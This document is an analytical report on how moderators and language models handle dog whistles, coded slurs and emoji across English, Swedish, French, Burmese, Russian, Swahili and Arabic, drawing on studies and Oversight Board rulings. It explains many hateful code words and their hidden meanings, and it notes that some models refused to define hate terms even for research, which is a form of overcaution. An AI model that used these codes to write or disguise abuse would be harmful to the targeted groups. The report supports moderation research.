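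A system that doesn't know a phrase's insulting sense will miss the post. One that knows it but ignores context will also flag harmless uses, such as recipes. One that interprets every use correctly but treats every insulting use as a violation will flag people who quote the insult to complain about it. Most published tests measure only one or two of these three abilities, so a high score on one test is weak evidence of the abilities it doesn't measure.

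### Knowing that a phrase can be a code

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, from research papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the persona the phrase signals, and at least one real example with its context. The most common personas are antisemitic, transphobic and racist, each with more than 70 entries.

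The researchers then asked a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 what the terms meant. They tested 480 spellings and variants with 12 prompts each. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and half included the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". The table gives the share of answers that contained the hidden meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
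| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the dog whistles in response to at least one prompt, so it had often learned the meaning but produced it only when prompted in the right way. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with homophones. Terms from formal politics were easier (56% of answers correct) than terms from online communities (29%), probably because journalists and academics have explained the political terms in print.

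Every term in this test was coded, and the word "secretly" in a prompt implies that. The test included no ordinary phrases, so it didn't measure how often GPT-3 would invent a hidden meaning for one. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to produce dog whistles itself, about a third of the phrases they checked were wrong. A moderator who asked GPT-3 whether each phrase in a post secretly meant something would probably get many false flags.

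*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) did include ordinary words in its test. It used 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, a misogynist forum for incels (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. For each forum, a doctoral researcher who specialises in its rhetoric labelled 3,050 words as in-group language or not. The researcher had to decide whether someone's use of the word in a neutral setting would make it more likely that the person belonged to the community. This criterion concerns persona, in Henderson and McCready's sense, and a word can meet it without hiding anything or expressing hatred.

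Seven open models from 2024 then labelled the same words. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.800 on the incel words and 0.644 on the Stormfront words. The gap is misleading because 1,401 of the incel words were in-group language, compared with only 399 of the Stormfront words. Labelling every word as in-group language would give an F1 of 0.63 for incels and 0.23 for Stormfront, so the model beat that baseline by more on Stormfront. Many of the incel words are also easy to spot because they reuse a few word parts, such as the ending "-cel". Without those words, the best score on the incel forum was 0.710.

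Example posts helped Llama 3.3 much more when it had to define a term. Given only the term and a definition of in-group language, it explained 44.7% of the incel terms correctly. When the prompt named the forum and included ten posts containing the term, it explained 90.3%. With ten posts, it explained 73.5% of the Stormfront terms. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't infer from the surrounding words. For example, a model could read many posts ending in KLASP without working out that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

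Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten of the sampled posts containing it were about helicopters. In a few cases the model refused to define a term because it was hate speech, mostly when the prompt did not mention research. An LLM moderator that did the same would fail on the posts that most need decoding.

### Telling coded uses from innocent ones

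Kruk and colleagues built a larger collection of dog whistles in use. They searched for terms from the Mendelsohn glossary in the US Congressional Record from 1900 to 2023 and in comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums, and found about 7.1 million passages. Keyword matching cannot distinguish coded uses from innocent ones, so the researchers first tested whether an LLM could.

They began with 100 passages, half of which contained a dog whistle. Of the other 50, 25 used a glossary word innocently and 25 contained no glossary word. Four LLMs and 62 crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk had to say whether a passage contained a dog whistle, pick it out and define it. The crowd workers chose the terms and definitions from lists of seven options. The table gives F1 scores, with the LLM results coming from prompts that included a few worked examples.

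| | Is there a dog whistle? | Which words? | What do they mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.883 | 0.760 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4 | 0.874 | 0.682 | 0.619 |
| Mixtral | 0.800 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.760 | 0.614 | 0.530 |
| Crowd workers | 0.648 | 0.336 | 0.297 |

The left-hand column makes the task look easier than it is. A program that flagged every passage containing a glossary word would catch all 50 dog whistles and wrongly flag the 25 innocent uses, for an F1 of 0.80. Mixtral only matched that score, and GPT-3.5 scored lower. The drop in scores from left to right shows that models often flagged a passage without correctly identifying the dog whistle in it. Sometimes they picked out provocative wording that wasn't coded.

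In a separate, very small trial, Mendelsohn and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in GPT-4, which connected "did you see Kyle?" with white supremacy but gave a false explanation. The real link is that the phrase sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". A wrong explanation matters in moderation when a person reviews the flag or the writer appeals.

The crowd workers found the right words less often than GPT-3.5 did, so a platform cannot expect ordinary staff to recognise these codes unaided. Their low scores do not show that LLMs would beat trained moderators.

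Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They gave the model a term, its hidden meaning and about ten passages containing it, and asked which passages used the coded sense. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4's precision on coded uses rose to 96% on a hand-labelled set of 124 passages, but recall fell because the method discarded any passage with inconsistent answers. Gemini, the best model in the earlier test, did much worse when it had to answer consistently. Its API also blocked some answers, such as those about passages containing "terrorists" or "groomers".

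The researchers then had GPT-4 sort a random sample of just over 100,000 of the 7.1 million passages, prompting it three times for each. This produced Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 passages with 298 dog whistles. The researchers checked 400 of these passages by hand and found that 85.3% used the dog whistle in the coded sense given in the glossary.

About one keyword match in six therefore ended up in the dataset. GPT-4 must have missed some coded uses, but even if it missed as many as it found, more than two thirds of the matches were not coded. These matches came from controversial forums, where coded uses are presumably more common than elsewhere, so a platform that added the glossary to its word list would mostly flag ordinary speech. Mendelsohn and colleagues give a similar warning about their own glossary, which lists "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as antisemitic codes, although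 people mostly use both to talk about banking.

The method also depends on the glossary, so it can only sort terms already listed there. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) provides a benchmark for the separate problem of finding unlisted terms. Even a listed term can acquire a new meaning. The glossary explains "terrorist" as a code for Muslims in general, but some Reddit users in the dataset used it to mean liberals who support gay and transgender rights. Counting passages with such new coded meanings as dog whistles raises the precision on the 400 checked passages to 89.4%.

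### Whether a coded use breaks a rule

Most of GPT-4's remaining mistakes involved speakers who used a coded meaning to discuss it. For example, in 2001 the US representative Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims abroad feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. Kruk and colleagues class her use of "terrorist" as referential, because it draws attention to a prejudice without promoting it. GPT-4 correctly recognised the coded sense. A platform that removed every coded use would also remove this kind of criticism.

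Some coded posts are harmless. One post in the incel forum advises its reader, entirely in in-group slang, to exercise for looks and health. Llama 3.3 translated it correctly, and the post contains nothing that needs removing. In another post from the same forum, the model translated "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. The phrase means committing a mass murder, as the man with those initials did. The slang in both posts identifies the writer as a member, so a system that scored posts by the amount of in-group language would treat them alike, even though only the second has a dangerous meaning.

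Words can also pass from a targeted group to the people who attack it. The glossary lists *goy*, a Yiddish word for a non-Jew, because antisemites use it to signal to one another. It also lists "baby mama", a phrase from African American English that racists use as code. A filter that ignored who was writing would wrongly flag posts by Jewish and Black users in particular. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people use coded language to evade censorship by authoritarian governments, as Weibo users did with "rice bunny", and that marginalised groups may use it to protect themselves.

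Moderation tools can also miss hateful posts that use dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, and filled the gap in each with the ordinary name of a group, a slur for it or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. Average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity were lower with dog whistles than with the ordinary names, although the rest of the sentence was just as hostile.

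Slurs also scored lower on average than the ordinary names, perhaps because the tool did not recognise the less common slurs as references to a group.

Perspective API estimates the chance that a reader would perceive a text as toxic, and most readers don't know the codes. A low score may therefore accurately predict their reaction even when the system misses a dog whistle. The templates are openly hostile sentences, but real dog whistles usually appear in mild ones, which would probably score even lower. The scores date from 2023 and don't measure how today's LLM moderators perform.

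### Asking Swedes what they hear

*Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that directly measured the second audience for dog whistles. In it, 900 Swedish citizens read sentences containing possible dog whistles and replaced those words with their own, keeping the meaning the same. Someone who replaced *återvandring* ("re-migration") with "deportation" had understood the coded sense, while someone who wrote about people choosing to move home had understood the literal one. Coders then sorted the answers into hidden meanings, literal meanings and unclear cases.

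This method avoids asking anyone whether a sentence "contains a dog whistle", which would hint at the answer. Hertzberg, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, used a Swedish language model trained on general text to represent people's answers. Dog whistles whose answers people found hard to label were also hard to separate in the model. Training data for a classifier would have the same weakness, because unclear cases get unclear labels.

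The best-documented Swedish code is *kulturberikare* ("culture enricher"), which literally compliments immigrants but is used ironically as an insult. Åkerlund (2021), in *Dog whistling far-right code words*, studied 2,336 uses of it between 1999 and 2020. The term began among neo-Nazis and later spread to more mainstream sites. It let users quietly identify with an imagined group of discontented white Swedes and express opposition to the "establishment". A classifier that looks for hostile vocabulary would miss the insult because the word is literally positive.

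Boholm and colleagues followed three terms from 2010 to 2024 on two Swedish discussion forums. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, and Familjeliv ("Family life") is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. The terms were *berika* ("enrich"), *återvandring* and *globalist*. All three were more common on Flashback, and *globalist* was almost twenty times as common there. To estimate how strongly a term carried its coded sense in a given quarter, they computed its intensity,

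1 − arccos(s) / π

where s is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers. One is the average representation of the sentences that contained the term on that forum in that quarter. The other is the average representation of the words that survey respondents had offered for its hidden meaning. Intensity is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are opposite. If people begin to write about re-migration in the way they write about deportation, the figure rises.

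The researchers then tested whether past changes on one forum helped predict changes on the other. For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes on Flashback predicted changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the reverse. For "globalist", the link was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with coded meanings spreading from the more radical forum to the milder one. The evidence is strongest for "enrich", because the other two terms were sometimes absent from Familjeliv for a whole quarter and the researchers had to fill in the missing values. Both forums may also have been reacting to the same news, with Flashback reacting sooner.

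*Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change* (Boholm and Sayeed, 2023), an earlier comparison of the same forums, found that the terms changed meaning at different rates in the two places. This supports Quaranto's view that the code is part of a community's habits. For moderation, it means that the forum where a word appears is evidence of its meaning, and that a classifier trained on posts from Flashback may misjudge the same word on Familjeliv.

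### From one country to another

On French forums, *Suédois* ("Swedes") can be a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ToxiFrench*, found it in a comment that called something "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, interpreted the comment as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living in Sweden. The same model decoded "Aldophite Laire", a made-up name that sounds like "Adolf Hitler" in French. It could work out that pun from its sound and a mention of extermination camps, but nothing in the other comment links Swedes to North Africans.

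The *Suédois* comment also reveals a weakness in how the researchers built their test. They collected 53,622 comments from a French video-game site and had GPT-4o-mini examine each one. If the model judged a comment harmless or gave it a low toxicity score, they labelled it "non-toxic" without further checking. About 90% of the comments were labelled this way, and a person labelled the rest. A dog whistle that the model took literally would therefore probably be labelled non-toxic, and a system that later missed it would be marked correct.

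On a sample of 500 comments, the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly with human ones, but a person who did not know the code would also have agreed with the model. The best systems, including GPT-4o-mini and a version of Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained, correctly classified about 87% of a balanced test set, but that figure is weak evidence of how well they detect dog whistles.

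Translated tests can also miss codes specific to the target language, because a translator can only carry over what the originals contain. In the French part of RTP-LX, a collection of English prompts adapted to other languages, Delaval and colleagues found a complaint to Barack Obama and a message to an American baseball player. The French is grammatical, but French users would be unlikely to write such things. A model could do well on this American material and still fail to recognize any French codes.

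No study described here trains a model on one country's dog whistles and tests it on another's, but de Kock and colleagues come close. They gave XLM-T, a multilingual model already trained on social media posts, extra training on their two mostly English forums, then trained it to rate how radical a post was, using mainly jihadist or alt-right posts. In English, extra training on the incel forum raised the model's macro F1 from 0.569 to 0.621 in the best case, even though the ideology was different. In French, the gains were smaller. Some features of extremist writing seem to carry over between movements within one language, but less so to another language. The experiment cannot separate the effects of language and local codes.

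Whether knowing a code in one language helps a moderator with codes in another probably depends on what the code refers to. Swedish *globalist* can be an antisemitic code, among other senses, and Boholm and colleagues connect it with conspiracy theories about the financier George Soros, whose name is also in the American glossary. A moderator who knows one of these codes can more easily understand the other. The French use of "Swedes" depends on a local joke, so knowing the American and Swedish terms in these studies would not help a moderator understand it.

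## Words and emoji that are slurs in one place and harmless in another

In *Hard Questions*, a post explaining how Facebook judged hate speech, Allan (2017) asked readers what the slogan "burn flags not fags" means. Richard Allan was then a Facebook vice-president for public policy. The slogan could be an attack on gay people, an attempt to reclaim the slur, or a call to burn flags in protest. In Britain, where "fag" is a common word for a cigarette, it could be advice to stop smoking. To interpret it, a moderator mainly has to know where the writer and the readers live. Unlike a dog whistle, the slogan need not carry a second message for an in-group.

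The best-documented mistakes of this kind come from Facebook and Instagram, because their owner, Meta, set up an outside panel called the Oversight Board that publishes its decisions on disputed posts and the reasons for them. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its recommendations.

### The Burmese word for chair

The Burmese word *kalar* (ကုလား) traditionally refers to people of Indian origin. Buddhist nationalists have turned it into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in western Myanmar. The same letters appear in everyday words unrelated to either group.

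| Burmese | Meaning | What separates it from the slur |
|---|---|---|
| *kalar htaing* | chair | the next syllable |
| *kalar pae* | chickpea or split pea | the next syllable |
| *kalarkaar* | curtain | the next syllable |
| *kalar oat* | camel | the next syllable, but not always |
| *ku la* | "cure?" | only the rest of the sentence |

In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the word "kalar". According to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship*, one user tested the filter with a post about sitting on a chair, eating split pea curry and watching an Indian film, and Facebook removed it. Another user lost a post asking whether a doctor cures people. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told friends about the ban, Facebook removed his post and barred him from posting, liking or sharing for 24 hours. Dozens of users reported similar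 bans, according to *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, an AFP story in Frontier Myanmar. Some 1,400 people expressed interest in a protest event called "We own Kalar".

These removals look like the result of a plain text search. Burmese does not normally put spaces between words, so a search for ကုလား also finds it inside ကုလားထိုင် ("chair"). Zin Win Htet, a user quoted by Global Voices, made the same diagnosis and suggested that the software should check the neighbouring letters. That would have prevented the removal of the posts about chairs, peas and curtains, but not the one about the doctor, because the verb "cure" and the ending that marks a question together spell the slur exactly.

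References to camels are even harder to moderate. myanmarinternet.info's *rohingya crisis* describes a Facebook hate campaign that compared Rohingya people to camels as a play on *kalar*. A filter that made an exception for the animal would have let some of the abuse through.

Zin Win Htet approved of the crackdown on nationalists, but still put symbols in the middle of *kalar* when writing about it. Algospeak is wording that people change to avoid what they believe automated moderation will catch. A filter that ignores context gives people with nothing to hide a reason to use algospeak.

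Facebook's written policy distinguished between uses of *kalar* more carefully than its software did. Allan wrote that the company meant to remove the word only when someone used it to attack a person or group, but admitted that it had trouble enforcing this because context was hard to understand. He said Facebook had since been able to get it right, but he expected a long-term challenge.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes a Burmese post from August 2017 that called for the killing of every *kalar* in the country. Facebook's translation tool translated it into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but a company official acknowledged that its detection systems also had difficulty with Burmese because of the way computers often display its fonts.

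### Wash bowls in Russian

In Russian, тазики (*taziks*) are wash bowls. Without its first letter, the word becomes азики (*aziks*), a derogatory term for Azerbaijanis. The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Armenians in Azerbaijan* concerns a post that used the first word to mean the second. The user had shared old photographs of churches in Baku, claimed that Armenians built the city, and described Azerbaijanis as nomads with no history. More than 45,000 people saw the post during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

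To recognize the insult, a reader must know Russian and the slur, and must read enough of the post to see that it is about a nation, not household goods. *Aziks* was on Facebook's internal slur list. A text search of the kind that seems to have failed in Myanmar would find it inside *taziks*, along with every advertisement for a wash bowl. The post also had full stops between the letters. Software can remove punctuation before searching, but that doesn't help distinguish the insult from the ordinary word for a bowl.

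Facebook removed the post, and the Board upheld the removal after commissioning its own linguistic analysis. The Board took the full stops as a sign that the author knew the word was prohibited. One dissenting minority thought the risk of violence was too remote to justify deleting a post on a matter of public concern, and would have considered a warning screen or limits on its spread. Another thought that comparing people to an object was offensive but not dehumanising.

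Even a correct removal can look like bias if the company does not explain it. Facebook told the author that the post broke the hate-speech rule, but not that the problem was a slur. The author believed that hostile Azerbaijani users had reported it. The Board recommended that Facebook always name the specific rule.

### Two Kenyan words

*Madoadoa* is Swahili for "stains" or "spots". It is harmless in a post about laundry, but in Kenyan election campaigns people have also used it for members of other ethnic groups living in a region, implying that they should be cleaned out.

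*Tugeges* comes from a Kikuyu word for someone so confused that they stare vacantly at the world. During the 2022 elections, Kenyans used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. In January 2024, Meta added it to the slur list for its Swahili markets, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns Meta's removal of a Facebook comment. In early 2025 Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu and a former deputy president, backed Raila Odinga, a Luo, for a post at the African Union. A Facebook user commented that Gachagua's statement was meant for *tugeges*, referring to his supporters. Meta's software detected the word, deleted the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal.

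The moderator had applied the list correctly, but the word should no longer have been on it. By 2025 many Kenyans used *tugeges* for anyone who followed a politician blindly, whatever their ethnicity. Kenya's social cohesion agency called the word hurtful and dehumanising in June 2024, but left it out of its lexicon of hate speech. After the Board asked about the listing, Meta reviewed it, removed the word in July 2025 and restored the comment, five months after it was posted. The Board concluded that the word should not have counted as a slur by then, and arguably not even in January 2024.

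A human reviewer cannot correct this kind of error on appeal if they have to follow the same slur list. Only an outside body with Kenyan experts found the error. The Board repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta consult affected groups and civil society when it audits its slur lists.

### *Shaheed*

The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident, in a natural disaster or while serving their country. Other languages have borrowed it, and in some Muslim communities it is a first name or surname. When a post used the word for someone on Meta's list of dangerous individuals, Meta treated it as praise and removed the post, without applying its usual exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion.

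Meta told the Oversight Board that *shaheed* probably led to more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. It had started to review the rule in 2020 without reaching agreement, and in 2023 asked the Board what to do. In March 2024 the Board called for an end to the blanket ban, which it found fell disproportionately on speakers of Arabic and of languages that had borrowed the word. Under its proposal, a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* comes down only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

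- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so;
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack.

Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation apply.

Meta had suggested six signals, including military language and references to looting or arson. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* describes how the company tested the shorter list on real posts from countries where the word is common. Initial results indicated that the shorter list caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech, and Meta accepted the change in full in July 2024. It published no error rates from the test. It also declined to release its classifiers' accuracy by language, so outsiders cannot compare their accuracy in Arabic and English.

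The new rule still requires judgement. Meta's example of a hard case is a post that calls a listed man *shaheed* and shows him holding a weapon. The post might be glorification or a news report, and the company doubted it could always tell which at scale.

After the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained *shaheed* and had over 50,000 views, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. The figure covers only widely seen posts and does not separate news and mourning from praise of terrorists, so it does not show whether looser rules let through more pro-terror content, as CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) had warned they would.

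### For and against lists

The argument for slur lists is strongest when violence is close. About 1,200 people died after Kenya's 2007 election, partly because of ethnic incitement. Meta therefore set its software to find and remove listed slurs in Swahili markets well before the 2027 election. The Board accepted this reasoning and wrote that Meta should not wait for a crisis to erupt before acting. Software can apply a list within seconds, while a person may need days, and lists can be used in languages for which Meta has few moderators and little training data.

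A list can also be even-handed where case-by-case judgement often isn't. Russians and Ukrainians have long had slang names for each other, *khokhol* ("topknot") and *moskal* ("Muscovite"). After fighting began in 2014, people in each country reported the other side's word as hate speech. Facebook agreed with both complaints and took down both words. Allan admits the decision was unpopular on both sides at first.

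Lists are also easier to correct than classifiers, which need new training examples. Once Meta deleted *tugeges* from its list, the list stopped producing false flags for that word.

But someone has to notice the mistake first, and Meta does not publish the lists. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, writes that civil society groups have asked for years to see the banned terms. The people most likely to know that a word has changed meaning cannot check whether Meta has noticed. Meta audits its slur lists, but *tugeges* stayed on one for about eighteen months.

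False flags also affect some groups more than others. A bad word-list entry affects everyone who uses the word, usually speakers of one language, while the people it is meant to stop can switch to another spelling. Global Voices predicted this for *kalar*, citing the experience of Chinese platforms. A mistaken removal may also lead to a strike or a ban, as it did in Kenya and Myanmar.

Much of the harm comes from what the platform does after a match. Meta can set its software to delete a post automatically or queue it for a person to review. Queuing keeps most of a list's value for flagging posts, provided the reviewer can read them. The new rule on *shaheed* is another compromise, because it requires a second sign in addition to the word. The Board also wants Meta to warn users, before they post, that their wording may break a rule, so they can change it. Meta's evidence that such warnings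 work was still tentative when the Board asked.

During a short emergency in a country where a platform lacks moderators, automatic deletion may still be better than leaving slurs up, even if it removes some harmless posts. It becomes harder to justify the longer the emergency lasts, because the platform has had time to hire people who know the word.

### What commercial classifiers do instead

A classifier should in principle avoid the *kalar* problem, because it scores the whole sentence. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five commercial services manage this in English. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent them more than five million queries, using four existing collections of texts that people had labelled as hateful or harmless. Two consist mainly of implicit hate, which uses stereotypes and hints; one of these, ToxiGen, is machine-written.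 The other two contain mostly open abuse, in short posts or longer comments.

Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts that a service flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Implicit, machine-written | Implicit, real posts | Explicit, short posts | Explicit, long comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 44 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| Google Natural Language | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 77 / 4 | 58 / 2 |
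| OpenAI Moderation | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 41 / 9 | 17 / 26 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 61 / 10 | 20 / 28 |
| Perspective API | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 42 / 21 | 3 / 21 |

The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI on the machine-written texts is probably a misprint, because the researchers also report an accuracy of 70.3%. Half of those texts are hateful, so that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

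Most services missed a lot of implicit hate and wrongly flagged many of the short posts. Google's was the exception, with many false flags everywhere. It flagged 385 of 400 machine-written texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Perspective API missed three quarters of the machine-written hate, partly because of where its threshold was set. It still gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

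To find the cause, the researchers took sentences that mentioned a minority and replaced the group's name with its majority counterpart, changing nothing else. Most minority names raised the hate score. For "gay" the average rise was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a classifier works somewhat like a word list, because it has learned from its training data that certain names tend to occur in hateful posts and counts the name itself as evidence.

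Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false flags and 1,086 misses. The false flags included neutral statements about a group, replies to hate speech, and slurs reclaimed by members of the group they target. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the misses were indirect hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an unfamiliar name, the English equivalent of calling Azerbaijanis "wash bowls". Respellings made up at most 3% of the misses, but the collections were built for other purposes and may contain few of them.

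Between a fifth and a third of the misses were hard to sort because the researchers were unsure why the service had failed, were unsure whether the text was hateful, or disagreed with its label. The rates are more than two years old, and the services may have changed since. The audit did not compare countries, so it cannot show how the services treat a word that is a slur in only one country.

### Monkey emojis in Brazil and Ireland

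A blocklist can't separate racist uses of the monkey emoji from harmless ones, because the emoji is the same in both. The Oversight Board examined the 150 public posts with the emoji that drew the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year, and found that it mostly accompanied monkey videos, memes and pranks. In discussions of Black people, it was sometimes used as a racist comparison, but it also appeared in commentary on racism and in jokes by users who seemed to be Black.

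Racist emoji use is a common form of abuse in football. The Board cites a study of tweets sent to players in 2020 that found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive messages. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist ones used emojis. A system that read only the words could have missed the abuse in those nearly 500 messages.

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. In one, a Facebook user in Brazil shared a scene from *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. To understand the post, a viewer has to know that the two Spanish clubs compete for young Brazilian players, that many of those players are Black, and that rival fans have taunted them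 as monkeys.

The other case takes less background knowledge to interpret. An Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning teenagers who shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. Someone replied that they hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to fun in the street with "all the" monkeys, using monkey emojis instead of the word.

Almost every stage of Meta's moderation failed:

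| Stage | Brazilian post | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | judged it harmless | could not tell that it was in English, so did nothing |
| User reports | 12 people reported it, and it stayed up | 62 people reported it, and it stayed up |
| Human review on appeal | left it up | left it up |
| After the Board took the case | Meta removed it | Meta removed it |

A fault in Meta's tools had also sent the Brazilian post to a first reviewer who did not know Portuguese. The human reviewers' mistakes are hard to blame on missing rules, because Meta's policy explicitly bans comparing Black people to apes and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible sign of such a comparison. Meta attributed the decisions to ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance on emojis, and problems with language and tools.

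The classifier's failure on the Irish comment is odd, since such systems have the most data for English. The emojis and short text may have interfered with language identification, though Meta did not give the cause.

Neither case involved an LLM. Meta told the Board that it now uses LLMs for a second opinion, mainly on posts that other systems have flagged for removal. This can catch posts flagged by mistake but does little about posts those systems miss. In January 2025 Meta also stopped removing most hateful posts on automatic detection alone and began waiting for user reports, except in places such as countries in crisis. Users reported the two posts dozens of times in total.

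In February 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have removed both posts. It asked Meta to audit the training data for its hate-speech classifiers and to keep adding examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses. It also asked Meta to actively monitor emojis around major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup, and to create a single framework against hateful campaigns that do not name their targets. The Board wrote in its reasoning, but not in its formal recommendations, that Meta should always send posts to reviewers with the right language and regional expertise.

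Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, responds to the Board's requests. Meta marked the request about training data as "Implementing in Full", but described mostly what it already did. It wrote that its data includes emojis across languages and that it generally updates the data every day, partly from user reports. The Board had also asked for the detailed results of a first audit, but Meta promised only to consider how to share "relevant insights" in a confidential update. It accepted the request about sporting events and declined the one about campaigns, saying it already does that work. Meta had told the Board that the routing fault was fixed and that reviews should now go to queues with the relevant expertise.

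Daily updates may not help much with this error. Meta writes that its classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions. If reviewers keep leaving up monkey emojis aimed at Black people, those decisions enter the training data as examples of harmless posts. An audit would have to look for wrong labels as well as missing emojis.

### Who reads the reports

In 2014, one contractor in Dublin reviewed all of Facebook's Burmese content, according to internal messages that Reuters saw. A second Burmese speaker started in early 2015. In Manila, reviewers who knew only English handled posts from Myanmar, and one of them recalled having to reply that they did not know the language.

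Facebook then hired quickly. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* reports that it had 99 Myanmar-language experts by November 2018. The company also said that in the third quarter of that year, its systems found 63% of the hate speech it removed in the country before any user reported it, up from 13%. That figure covers only the posts that Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

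Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers 232 public Facebook posts that the group collected between August 2025 and July 2026 and judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Three quarters contained slurs or mocked people's identity. Only 1% called openly for violence, partly because the group reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out.

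The researchers waited a month to see what would disappear, then reported the rest from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar and appealed every rejection.

| Point in the test | Posts still online | Share of the 232 |
|---|---|---|
| When found | 232 | 100% |
| After one month | 100 | 43% |
| After reports | 97 | 42% |
| After appeals | 84 | 36% |

The first drop may overstate how much Facebook removed, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it or the author took a post down. The reports are a clearer test, and Facebook accepted three out of 100. The median decision time was four days for a report and six and a half for an appeal. By then, most of the people who would ever see a post had probably seen it.

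Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers filed them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours, while acceptances came at irregular times. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook closes some reports automatically when they reach a deadline, but cannot rule out batch processing. If Facebook does close reports automatically, some rejections that look like poor judgement by reviewers involved no review, and better routing by language would not help with those posts.

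The sample is not representative, and it includes only hateful posts that Facebook missed. The researchers searched for hateful posts, so the study does not measure how often Facebook still removes a post about chairs. They also withheld the posts' wording to avoid spreading it and exposing people, so nobody else can check their judgements or count how many posts relied on a pun or a code.

The test took place after Meta changed its policy in January 2025. Facebook removed 12.2 million pieces of hateful content worldwide in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to company figures cited by Human Rights Myanmar. The group does not claim that the policy change caused the results in Myanmar, and there is no equivalent test from before the change. But a system that relies on users to report slurs depends on how those reports are handled, and in this test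 97 of 100 reports left the post up.

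## How coded terms change as moderation adapts

When Facebook banned *kalar*, one user in Myanmar who supported the crackdown put symbols in the middle of the word to keep writing about it. If Facebook had added that spelling to its filter, the user would have needed another. Moderators and users often adapt to each other in this way.

### From banned word to new word

When a platform or government filters a term, users usually replace it, and the replacement spreads until it is so recognisable that moderators filter it too. *China* (2024), a statement by the writers' organisation PEN International, gives examples from the Chinese internet.

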